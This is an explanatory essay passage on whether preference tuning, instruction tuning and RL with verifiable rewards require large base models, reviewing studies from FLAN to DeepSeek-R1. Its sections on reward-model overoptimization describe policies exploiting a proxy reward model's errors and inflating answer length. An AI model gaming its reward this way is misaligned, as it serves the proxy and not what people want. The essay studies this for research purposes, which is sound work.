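An earlier Google study, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), found an even higher threshold using supervised training alone. It introduced FLAN, a 137B model fine-tuned on 62 existing language datasets rephrased as instructions, a method called instruction tuning. Because this method involves no human comparisons, the study can't show whether RLHF has a threshold, but it raises the same question of whether small models can learn to follow instructions in general.

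Wei and colleagues tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks. They then measured accuracy on three types of task that the models had not trained on: judging whether one sentence implies another, answering factual questions and commonsense reasoning. Tuning substantially raised accuracy for the models with 68 billion parameters or more and lowered it for those with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggested that learning 40 tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity, leaving none for following new instructions.

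Later results make that explanation unlikely. *The Flan Collection* (2023) describes a similar experiment on Google's T5 models, which range from under 100 million to 11 billion parameters, with up to 1,873 tasks. Adding tasks kept improving performance on unseen tasks at every size except the smallest. If 40 tasks could use up the capacity of an 8B model, more than a thousand should have exceeded the capacity of T5-Base, which has about 250 million parameters. The comparison isn't exact, because T5 differs from the FLAN models in design and pretraining objective. The T5 experiment also shows the benefit of adding more tuning tasks, not the benefit of tuning over no tuning.

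The original recipe may have suited large models better than small ones. Every FLAN model received the same 30,000 training steps at the same learning rate. One of the three test categories was commonsense reasoning, where the model often had to complete a sentence and instructions were largely redundant. Even the 137B model improved on only three of seven tasks of this general kind. Wei and colleagues cited other teams' gains on unseen tasks with models of 11 billion and even 140 million parameters.

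*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) catalogued skills that seemed to appear only in large models, but it notes that better data, architectures or training procedures may produce the same skills in smaller ones. The smallest model that shows a skill under one training method therefore gives only an upper limit on the size the skill requires.

The alignment tax may have changed in the same way. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports on NVIDIA's 2025 RLHF training of two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that reason at length before answering. Both were trained against a reward model with 72 billion parameters. The table shows the change in score from RLHF alone.

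| Test | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | +3.5 | +0.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | +10.6 | +9.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | +3.1 | +4.3 |

RLHF improved the 8B model's scores on all five tests, although FLAN tuning had hurt models of that size and 8B is slightly below Anthropic's estimate of the crossover. The researchers attributed the gains largely to shorter, less repetitive answers, which is consistent with the tiny change in general knowledge. They had also removed mathematics prompts from RLHF after finding that including them lowered AIME scores by 2%, so the gains depended partly on the choice of prompts.

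The one large remaining loss was on IFEval, which checks literal compliance with instructions such as word limits. The 8B model lost about 21 points and the 14B model more than 10. The researchers attributed the drop to a reward model that favored generally pleasing answers over strict compliance, and a later round of training on checkable instructions more than recovered the loss. A larger policy would not necessarily have fixed this mismatch between the reward and the test.

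### Larger policies, smaller gains

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI tested the effect of policy size while holding the reward model fixed. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used InstructGPT's 6B reward model in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and evaluated the results with the gold model.

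A 6B policy gained less gold reward than a 1.2B policy trained against the same proxy reward model, although the 6B policy started and finished higher. This held for proxies with 12 million and 3 billion parameters. A ceiling on win rates can't explain the smaller gain, because reward scores have no upper limit.

The larger policy probably gained less because its answers were more uniformly good, which left less variation for the reward model to select from. It was not exploiting the proxy's mistakes any more than the smaller policy was, since both reached their best gold score at nearly the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. But Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and Anthropic's seven policies had improved at similar rates against a fixed reward model. OpenAI had first trained its policies on human demonstrations and Anthropic had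 not, which might explain the difference.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found the same decline in larger models. The study trained policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters from the GLM family, developed by Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on three tests of mathematics, programming and science fell from 4.4 points for the 9B policy to 1.9 for the 200B policy. Gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters.

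The gain almost certainly shrank in log-odds too. The 9B model averaged 32% on the three tests before RLHF, so its 4.4-point gain equals about 0.20 in log-odds. The 200B model's 1.9-point gain would match that only if the model had started at about 88%, which is implausible for tests this hard in 2024.

Hou and colleagues suspected inaccurate reward models, and data from Anthropic offers some support. Anthropic's final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for replies from the original models, 70% for replies that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% for replies from models already trained with RLHF. Good answers are harder to rank than mediocre ones, so a reward model makes more errors when the policy is strong.

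The GLM experiments also show that an alignment tax can depend on the choice of algorithm. Before RLHF, the 9B model scored 71.4 on MMLU. Training it with PPO against the 32B reward model lowered the score to 70.4 or 69.4, depending on how many answers the policy wrote per prompt. With GRPO, which rates each answer relative to others for the same prompt, it scored 72.0 and 71.4. These differences are small enough to be partly noise, but the model's size alone does not explain the tax.

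### What a larger reward model adds

If small models do badly in RLHF because they judge badly, then a larger reward model should help them. Prediction accuracy suggests that the benefit is modest. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues fitted the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 ln(P/10^11) + 0.015 ln(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. Doubling the model adds about 0.5 percentage points, less than a third of what OpenAI found for summaries, and doubling the data adds about 1.0, much the same as OpenAI found. By Anthropic's formula, a reward model of GPT-2's size would be only about 3 points less accurate than one with 52 billion parameters.

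When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained reward models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, they saw a fairly sharp change in behavior between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. The GPT-2 model of 2019 falls between those sizes. This is some of the best evidence for a minimum model size in the task that went wrong in 2019, though it concerns judging summaries rather than writing them. Bai and colleagues wondered whether the jump arose because a 6B model had written the summaries, but most of the summaries came from people or smaller models. OpenAI's seven reward models had improved fairly steadily with size on the same kind of data, so the jump may reflect something particular to Anthropic's training.

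Accuracy on ordinary answers also understates the value of size, because RL seeks out the answers that a reward model overrates. In Anthropic's experiments, small policies that trained against reward models of their own size eventually did poorly by the standards of the 52B reward model. Gao and colleagues measured this effect for proxies from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, gold reward during RL follows

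R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The first term represents the gain from optimization, and the second represents the loss from exploiting the proxy's errors. Gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. Larger proxies had a smaller β and nearly the same α. If β falls from 0.5α to 0.4α, for example, the peak gold reward rises by about a third, and the policy can move 2.7 times as far in KL divergence before gold reward starts to fall. The coefficients changed smoothly with reward-model size, with no threshold in the range tested. Two proxies below 3 million parameters did little better than chance.

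The amount of data had more of a threshold effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance, and larger models did not need much less data to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues added that other findings inside OpenAI contradicted this last point. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a smoother relationship. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold reward grew in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about four-fifths as much as going from 600 to 6,000. By either account, the 5,000 comparisons used to train GPT-2 to write cheerful prose were enough for a useful reward model.

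For modern assistants, a larger reward model helps mainly by giving less reward to superficial features. *Nemotron-Cascade* compares reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, each used to train the same 7B policy. It evaluates the results on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which an AI model compares answers to difficult user requests. The 72B reward model gave the best results once the scoring adjusted for style. The 7B reward model raised scores largely by making answers longer, and small reward models needed extra measures, such as a KL penalty, to keep training stable. The 72B reward model also led to scores about 3% higher on AIME, but the choice of reward model made almost no difference to programming results.

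Methods that don't use a separate reward model show a similar weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models trained directly on comparisons relied more on simple features such as length.

In the GLM experiments, however, a larger reward model gave mixed results. Replacing a 9B reward model with a 32B one raised a 9B policy's average on five tests from 52.3 to 53.5, but the smaller reward model did clearly better on AlignBench, a Chinese test of general chat. Hou and colleagues suggested that the larger one had overfitted to noise in people's preferences.

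### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main experiments. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that Anthropic had increased the size of the reward model together with the policy, although Anthropic also ran separate tests with a fixed 52B reward model.

| Experiment | Reward model | Measure | Gain as the policy grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Grew with the policy | Crowdworkers' preferences | About constant |
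| Bai and colleagues | Grew with the policy | Zero-shot benchmarks | Turned from loss to gain |
| Wei and colleagues | None | Accuracy on unseen tasks | Turned from loss to gain |
| InstructGPT | Fixed at 6B | Labelers' preferences | Constant or slightly larger |
| Gao and colleagues | Fixed at 12M or 3B | Gold reward | Shrank |
| Hou and colleagues | Fixed at 32B or 200B | Reasoning tests | Shrank |

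Most of the disagreement comes from how payoff was measured. Both cases where a loss turned into a gain involve abilities that the training did not target. Anthropic's crowdworkers were not grading trivia or story completion, and Google deliberately tested FLAN on types of task it had left out of training. Where researchers measured what the training was meant to improve, small models gained at least roughly as much as large ones. The GLM results belong in this second group, even though they come from benchmarks, because 60% of the reward model's data was mathematics and programming problems, many labeled for correctness.

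The reward model probably explains some of the rest of the disagreement between these results. A larger policy starts with better answers, which leaves a fixed reward model less to correct and makes the remaining differences harder to score accurately. Enlarging the reward model along with the policy can offset this, which may be why Anthropic saw a constant gain while OpenAI and the GLM team saw a shrinking one. No experiment here varied the two sizes independently with human judges, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

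For people's preferences, these results favor a constant or shrinking gain over a gate. The case for a gate is stronger for general assistants, which have to improve at conversation without getting worse at everything else. Anthropic's 2022 recipe, applied to a model of GPT-2's size, would have produced an assistant that people liked better but that did worse on tests. A team that got this result might reasonably have concluded that RLHF damages models and looked for a different method.

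A constant gain also leaves large models ahead in absolute terms. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), a survey, highlights a result from Google's 2022 follow-up to FLAN, in which a 540B model without instruction tuning outscored an 8B model tuned on 1,836 tasks. This is the reverse of the InstructGPT result, probably because Google measured accuracy on academic tests rather than preferences about open-ended writing. Accuracy on those tests depends heavily on knowledge and reasoning from pretraining. Crowdworkers preferred conversational replies from Anthropic's best model to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers cautioned that this may not reflect performance on real tasks.

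## 2023 to 2026: later fine-tuning methods on small and old base models

Most of the experiments so far tested new fine-tuning methods on models that were also new. From 2023, researchers also tried new methods on older models, including the GPT-2 weights from 2019. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 could follow simple instructions and scored far higher on some language tests, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must be near GPT-3's scale to benefit. However, it was trained on answers written by ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2019.

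### GPT-2 trained on ChatGPT's answers

In *LaMini-LM*, Wu, Waheed and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 at 124 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, along with several other families of small models. They trained the models to imitate short answers that gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, wrote to 2.58 million instructions. Some of the instructions came from existing collections such as FLAN, and the rest were newly generated.

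This is supervised fine-tuning, with no comparisons and no reward model. It still passes on some effects of RLHF, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human preferences and the small models copied the kind of answers it gave.

Five passes over about 215 million tokens of instructions and answers take roughly 5 × 10^18 operations for the 774M model, or about 0.5% of its estimated pretraining compute. OpenAI could easily have supplied that compute in 2019, but obtaining the answers would have been harder, since there are about 200 times as many of them as there were prompts in InstructGPT's supervised stage.

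The table shows average scores on 15 language tests, given with no worked examples in the prompt. EleutherAI made GPT-Neo and GPT-J, the chip company Cerebras made Cerebras-GPT, and Meta made LLaMA.

| Base model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 47.4 | 50.6 | +3.2 |
| GPT-2, 774M | 51.4 | 60.8 | +9.4 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 53.0 | 63.0 | +10.0 |
| Cerebras-GPT, 111M | 44.8 | 45.5 | +0.7 |
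| Cerebras-GPT, 590M | 47.9 | 52.6 | +4.7 |
| Cerebras-GPT, 1.3B | 49.7 | 55.4 | +5.7 |
| GPT-Neo, 125M | 47.2 | 46.2 | −1.0 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3B | 54.6 | 59.0 | +4.4 |
| GPT-J, 6B | 58.3 | 64.7 | +6.4 |
| LLaMA, 7B | 58.3 | 65.7 | +7.4 |

Models with just over 100 million parameters gained little or nothing. Every model with at least 590 million parameters gained, and the two larger GPT-2 models gained more than LLaMA, which has several times as many parameters. GPT-J and LLaMA received only half as many training passes, however, so they might have gained more with equal training. If there is a minimum size for this kind of tuning, the model OpenAI used in 2019 was already above it.

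The averages conceal large differences between tests, though. Each cell below gives GPT-2's accuracy before and after tuning.

| Test | Guessing | 124M | 774M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (is a film review positive?) | 50% | 53 → 85% | 49 → 92% | 49 → 94% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 33% | 36 → 39% | 36 → 63% | 37 → 68% |
| ARC (school science questions) | 25% | 23 → 26% | 25 → 31% | 29 → 36% |
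| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 25% | 31 → 31% | 45 → 44% | 51 → 48% |

Most of the improvement comes from tests of sentiment and sentence implication. At 774M, the sentiment test SST and three implication tests (two versions of MultiNLI, and RTE) contribute 85% of the total gain, while the other eleven tests rise by an average of 1.9 points. Some of the instructions came from collections that cover these kinds of task, so GPT-2 had probably been trained on many of the kinds of task it was tested on. Wei and colleagues, who found that FLAN tuning hurt models of up to 8 billion parameters, deliberately avoided such overlap, which may be one reason their results look so much worse.

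Even so, the two tests with large gains depend on model size differently. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, learned to recognize positive reviews but did barely better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another. The 774M model learned that second task fairly well. With this recipe, GPT-2 seems to need somewhere between 124 and 774 million parameters to learn sentence implication, while sentiment shows no such threshold in the range tested.

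Size does not fully predict which models benefit most from tuning. Before tuning, the 774M GPT-2 and the 1.3B Cerebras-GPT both did little better than guessing on MultiNLI. Afterwards, GPT-2 reached 63% and the larger Cerebras model only 47%. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 models generally started ahead of Cerebras models of similar size, and suggested that a model's initial performance may be related to how well it does after tuning. The two models' initial scores on MultiNLI, however, would not have predicted the gap between them.

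They also asked people to rate the models' answers to 114 everyday requests on a four-point scale from fully satisfying to unacceptable. Larger models generally did better, as on the automatic tests, but T5-based models with about 200 million parameters were competitive with the 1.5B GPT-2. T5's separate component for reading the input may make it better suited to instructions, and some of the T5 models had already been instruction-tuned. All the tuned models did poorly at programming, mathematics and logical reasoning.

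Fluent answers could also be badly wrong. Asked to describe the fantasy series *The Witcher*, a tuned T5 model about the size of the 774M GPT-2 described a German crime film directed by Christopher Nolan. Arora (2023), in *LaMini-LM*, checked three answers from the 1.5B GPT-2 and found them unsatisfactory. This small sample is still a useful corrective to the test scores, on which the same model narrowly beat Alpaca, a version of the 7B LLaMA tuned at Stanford. Alpaca scored far higher on HellaSwag (69% against 48%), and its average was lower mainly because it did badly at judging whether one sentence implies another.

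### Dolly and answers written by people

Databricks, a data and AI company, made a stronger claim for fine-tuning in March 2023. In *Hello Dolly*, Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-J, a two-year-old model with 6 billion parameters, for 30 minutes on one machine, using the roughly 50,000 examples that Stanford had used for Alpaca. When asked for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, the original GPT-J produced an invented discussion of Poe's life, while the tuned model, Dolly, wrote the letter. Dolly also listed five science fiction books to read next, with one title repeated.

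Conover and colleagues suggested that much of the improvement in models like ChatGPT may come from focused instruction data "rather than larger or better-tuned base models." Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they published only a handful of side-by-side examples and no scores. In those examples, the model goes from continuing a request to carrying it out, a change that a good prompt had already partly produced in GPT-3. The examples do show that very little training can produce this change in a model about a thirtieth the size of GPT-3. GPT-J's gain of 6.4 points on the language tests, after fine-tuning on a different and much larger dataset, is better evidence that older base models benefit.

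Dolly's training data, the Alpaca dataset, also came from a stronger model. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated its text, according to *Dolly Replication*, an independent copy of the project. For Dolly 2.0, released that April, Databricks replaced this data with about 15,000 instructions and answers written by its employees, and used them to tune the 12B version of Pythia. Databricks said the new model was not state of the art but followed instructions surprisingly well, in a way the base model did not.

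Dolly 2.0's 15,000 examples are close to the number that InstructGPT's labelers supplied, and a company could have commissioned them in 2019. Dolly 2.0 suggests that a base model can start following instructions without training on a stronger model's answers. However, Pythia-12B is 15 times the size of the GPT-2 model that OpenAI used for RLHF, and Databricks' description is weaker evidence than a measured win rate.

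### Preference tuning without reinforcement learning

Neither Dolly nor the tuned GPT-2 models used preferences directly. For that, the closest experiments come from the paper that introduced direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO rearranges the reweighting formula from the first section so that the reward of an answer becomes β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels when two answers are compared. Training can then apply the usual pairwise loss,

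−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/ρ(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/ρ(y_l|x))),

directly to the language model, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on GPT-2-large, the same 774M model that OpenAI had used in 2019. After supervised training on film reviews, the model's task was to continue a review with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier, rather than human labelers, supplied six comparisons for each of 25,000 review openings. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the starting model. It also outperformed a version of PPO that was given the classifier's true scores.

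PPO had therefore not used all of GPT-2's potential, at least in this implementation. This does little to explain why the 2019 summaries failed, because the 2019 sentiment experiments had already worked. The researchers also say they chose GPT-2-large and a larger classifier because the smaller default models wrote poor text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards. So a weak base model caused practical problems even on this easy task.

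The researchers also tested DPO on a harder task, replying to requests in Anthropic's public dataset of conversations. They first trained Pythia-2.8B to imitate the replies that people had preferred, and then ran DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model did better than the preferred replies in the dataset, which a larger language model had written. It roughly matched a method that used much more computation, generating 128 replies and keeping the one a reward model scored highest.

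Rafailov and colleagues also tried a publicly available 6B Pythia model that other developers had trained with PPO on the same conversations. They found no prompt or sampling setting at which it did better than the untuned 2.8B model. The smaller Pythia did improve with a different method, so the PPO model's poor result does not show that Pythia was too weak for preference tuning.

The same paper's summarization experiment isolates the preference step best, because people judged the results. Both methods started from the same supervised GPT-J model and used OpenAI's 2020 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Each row shows how often people preferred the named model's summaries to those of the PPO model at its best setting.

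| Model | Sampling temperature | Preferred to PPO at temperature 0 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.25 | 58% | 0.32 |
| Supervised only | 0.25 | 43% | −0.28 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 17% | −1.59 |

Preference tuning added about 0.6 in log-odds with DPO and 0.3 with PPO. With 272 responses for DPO and 122 for the supervised model, the DPO figure could be off by about 0.4, and the PPO figure could be due to chance. DPO's gain was 0.9 when judged by GPT-4 with its more reliable prompt, so automatic judging may somewhat overstate the gains from preference tuning.

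In 2020, OpenAI's 6.7B feedback model was 1.1 ahead of a 13B supervised model. GPT-J is nearly the same size and its developers had the same comparisons, yet it appears to have gained about half as much. The two results are only loosely comparable because the judges and baselines differed. One plausible reason for the smaller gain is that the comparisons were between summaries by OpenAI's models, which may not have covered the mistakes GPT-J typically makes.

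The last row of the table shows the effect of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The same PPO model's outputs at temperature 1 lost 83% of comparisons with its outputs at temperature 0, a bigger effect than either method of preference tuning had. Careless sampling can therefore make a working method look like a failure, which researchers could easily mistake for a weakness of the base model.

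### A chatbot of roughly GPT-2's class for $100

By 2025, an individual could train a GPT-2-class model and turn it into a chatbot. That October, Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every stage from raw text to a chat window. The basic version has 561 million parameters and takes four hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, at a rental cost of about $100. A repeat of the run used 11.2 billion tokens of text and about 3.8 × 10^19 operations, roughly a fiftieth of the estimate for the largest GPT-2 (HarleyCooper, 2025, *nanochat*).

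Nanochat's base model scores 0.222 on CORE, a combined measure of 22 language tests. The project's *Leaderboard* lists a score of 0.257 for the largest GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Training nanochat for twelve hours instead of four raises its score slightly above GPT-2's. By 2026, improvements to the code had cut the cost of matching GPT-2 to about $48.

The table shows how the $100 model performed after each later stage. Mid-training continues next-token training on conversations and test-style questions, and SFT follows.

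| Test | After mid-training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science, four options) | 35.6% | 38.8% | – |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science, four options) | 28.8% | 28.1% | – |
| MMLU (general knowledge, four options) | 31.1% | 31.5% | – |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 6.7% | 8.5% | – |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.5% | 4.6% | 7.6% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the first three tests, so the model's scores show little knowledge, and SFT hardly changes that. The gain on HumanEval is three problems out of 164. The RL stage trains on math problems with checkable answers, so nanochat's results don't measure what training on human preferences would add.

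Its conversation is better than these scores might suggest. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, calls a sample exchange "almost coherent", and Karpathy compares talking to the model with talking to a kindergartener. The model can write a simple story or poem and keep to the form of a dialogue, but its facts are unreliable. Tools can compensate for some weaknesses. In a sample conversation in Nekochu's *nanochat d24*, a 1.38B version prices some fruit by sending each multiplication to a Python interpreter.

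A model of this class can therefore learn from examples to write like an assistant. Preference tuning might well make its answers more pleasant, but a user who needed correct answers would still have little reason to rely on it. The same would probably have been true of GPT-2 in 2019, even if OpenAI had collected better labels.

### Stronger teachers and longer pretraining

These results don't settle what went wrong in 2019, partly because much of the training data came from far stronger models. ChatGPT's answers gave GPT-2 millions of examples of good behavior, longer and more consistent than human labelers could have written at a similar price. Even the Pythia dialogue experiment, which used real human preferences, began by training its model to imitate a larger model's replies.

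A written answer also contains far more information than a preference. Choosing the best of four summaries conveys at most two bits, so the 60,000 labels used for each of OpenAI's main 2019 summarizers contained at most 15 kilobytes of information about what people wanted. ChatGPT's answers in the LaMini dataset total 85 million tokens. Much of that text is predictable, but the difference is still so large that GPT-2's success after training on these answers does not show that it could have learned as much from preferences.

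The tuned GPT-2 models also depended indirectly on large-scale pretraining. They were pretrained in 2019, but someone first had to build a model that could write the answers they were tuned on. If that model had to be GPT-3-scale, the small models' success is compatible with the view that progress had to wait for computing power, even though they used little of it themselves.

The other problem is that developers pretrain current small models for much longer than older ones. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, was pretrained on about 170 times as many tokens as the estimated total for GPT-2. Successful fine-tuning of such a model is evidence against a minimum size, but the model may already be well past a level of ability that GPT-2 never reached.

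Dolly 2.0's human-written data avoids the first problem, and the original GPT-2 avoids the second. No experiment described here avoids both, uses a task as demanding as summarization, and measures what preference fine-tuning adds.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test of the labels' effect would start from the original 774M GPT-2 weights and keep the 2019 Reddit posts, summary length and number of labels. Every version would begin from the same supervised model, trained on human-written summaries alone. Only the labels would differ, with some versions using the quick judgments of 2019 and others using judgments from labelers trained as in 2020. Both groups of labelers should judge GPT-2's own summaries, since OpenAI's released comparisons include summaries from stronger models.

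Researchers could then repeat the same design with a stronger base model, and with reward models of two sizes for each policy. That would separate the ability to write a good summary from the ability to recognize one. They should tune both DPO and PPO a fair amount, use several random seeds, and compare the results at equal length and at each model's best temperature.

None of this would be expensive by current standards. OpenAI's RL stage took about 320 GPU-days for a 6.7B model in 2020, so a 774M model should need around 40 on the same hardware if GPU time is proportional to model size. The human labels would probably cost more than the computing.

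The 2020 trend implies that a model of this size would achieve a 58% win rate over the posters' own summaries. A result near 58% would suggest that the labels and the training recipe were mostly to blame for the poor results in 2019. If GPT-2 improved only with a larger reward model, the main limit would be its ability to judge summaries. If it failed even with the larger reward model, the main limit would be its ability to write them.

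## 2025 and 2026: the same question in training on checkable answers

In RLHF, a poor result can mean that the model rarely writes good answers or that the reward model fails to score them highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes the second possibility by replacing the reward model with a program. The program compares the model's answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs its code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If RLVR needs a minimum level of ability, it must therefore be ability at producing answers.

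The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method widely known. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes applying RL to the company's largest base model without any SFT. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 19, almost the same multiplier as in the first section's worked example. The starting accuracy was also close to the 18% at which the gain in that example peaks. But this base model took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3, so the result doesn't show what a weaker model could do.

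### The sampling limit

RLVR can only reinforce correct answers that the model produces during training. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of this probability over a set of problems, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, sampled 16 attempts at each problem and scored each attempt by how far its reward was above or below the group's average. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

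| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts include a success | Chance that they include both a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 97% | 97% |
| 99% | 100% | 15% |

DeepSeek trained on 32 problems in each training step. If the model's success rate on each problem were 0.01%, a useful problem would come up about once every 20 steps. At 20%, about 31 of the 32 problems in each step would be useful. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says that when a base model cannot guess well, "there is no learning signal whatsoever."

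### RL on a barely trained model

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026) tested how early in pretraining RLVR starts to work. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and ran RL on each copy until it stopped improving. For a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens, RL raised the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, from about 2% to 18%, an elevenfold increase in the odds of a correct answer.

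Pretraining that copy took about 2.4 × 10^19 operations. This is less than the $100 version of nanochat used, about a fortieth of the estimate for the 774M GPT-2, and about 1/13,000 of GPT-3's compute. The sampling limit helps explain why such a weak model could learn. The researchers drew 32 attempts per problem. If every attempt had a 2% chance of success, 48% of problems would yield at least one correct answer.

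The RL stage itself took considerable compute. Ten passes over about 80,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each problem per pass, produce about 26 million answers. At 160 tokens each, these answers contain as much text as the model was pretrained on.

Some runs on copies with between 4 and 10 billion tokens of pretraining failed, depending on the random seed, and the 18% comes from a run that worked. In one failed run, the model got credit for formatting its answers correctly but didn't learn to solve the problems, so its reward on held-out problems stalled at 10%. By 10 billion tokens, the failures had stopped. This looks like a threshold, though at far less compute than GPT-2's.

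This result may not apply to a model trained on ordinary web text. About a fifth of the pretraining data was high-quality mathematics, which Bansal and colleagues acknowledge is more than usual. GPT-2 was trained on a general collection of web pages, so it might have needed much more text to reach the same starting point.

RL worked less well on MATH, a set of competition problems. To improve the result, the researchers pretrained a model with 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. It scored higher than the 1B model both before and after RL, but RL raised its score by no more than it had raised the 1B model's. They also pretrained a new 1B model with another 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning mixed in. RL raised this model's score by substantially more than either of the others', even though its pretraining took less than a third as much compute as the 4B model's.

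Those extra tokens closely matched the test. More than a billion were worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model had in effect seen many demonstrations before RL began. The result shows that suitable text can help RL more than a fourfold increase in model size, but it doesn't show that a model needs no demonstrations.

Bansal and colleagues also found that a base model's pass@k predicted its score after RL. This finding is useful for choosing a model but is weaker evidence about how much RL adds. The 4B model started and ended with better scores than the original 1B model, but its gain was no larger.

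Drawing more attempts per problem did not overcome the limit. In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues compared 5 attempts with 64 on a set of easy problems and a set of hard ones, and final accuracy was similar. This may be because the same compute covers about 13 times as many problems with 5 attempts each, which offsets the lower chance of solving any one of them. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer is 5% with 5 attempts and 47% with 64.

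### Why some small models failed

In DeepSeek's early experiments, by contrast, RL repeatedly failed to improve the AIME scores of two smaller models, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). One model had 7 billion parameters, and the other was a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. As their answers grew longer, both models tended to repeat themselves and made no use of the extra length. RL produced large gains only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. The company concluded that the success of RL from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and advised researchers to use large models.

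In a counterexample from the same supplement, DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it was released before the first reasoning models, so its pretraining data could not have included their worked solutions. Seven billion parameters were therefore enough for RL to work on competition problems. DeepSeek does not give the starting scores of the two models that failed, so it is hard to tell whether they lacked mathematical training, ran into the sampling limit or were trained with an unsuitable recipe.

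Small models can also use long reasoning after training on examples of it. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 1.5B Qwen model on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, with no RL. That model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, and a 7B version scored 55.5%. The smaller models in the early experiments probably lacked a way to discover such reasoning, since models of similar size could reproduce it. But a much stronger model had to exist first to write the examples, as with GPT-2 and ChatGPT's answers.

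Comparing two models of the same size helps identify what a base model needs. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used identical RL to train Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after training Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

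Before RL, Qwen checked its work, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues tested whether these habits explained the difference by fine-tuning Llama on a small set of solutions by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed them. RL then improved Llama as much as it had improved Qwen, even when every solution in the set was wrong. Solutions filled with placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30–35%, so longer answers alone did not explain the benefit.

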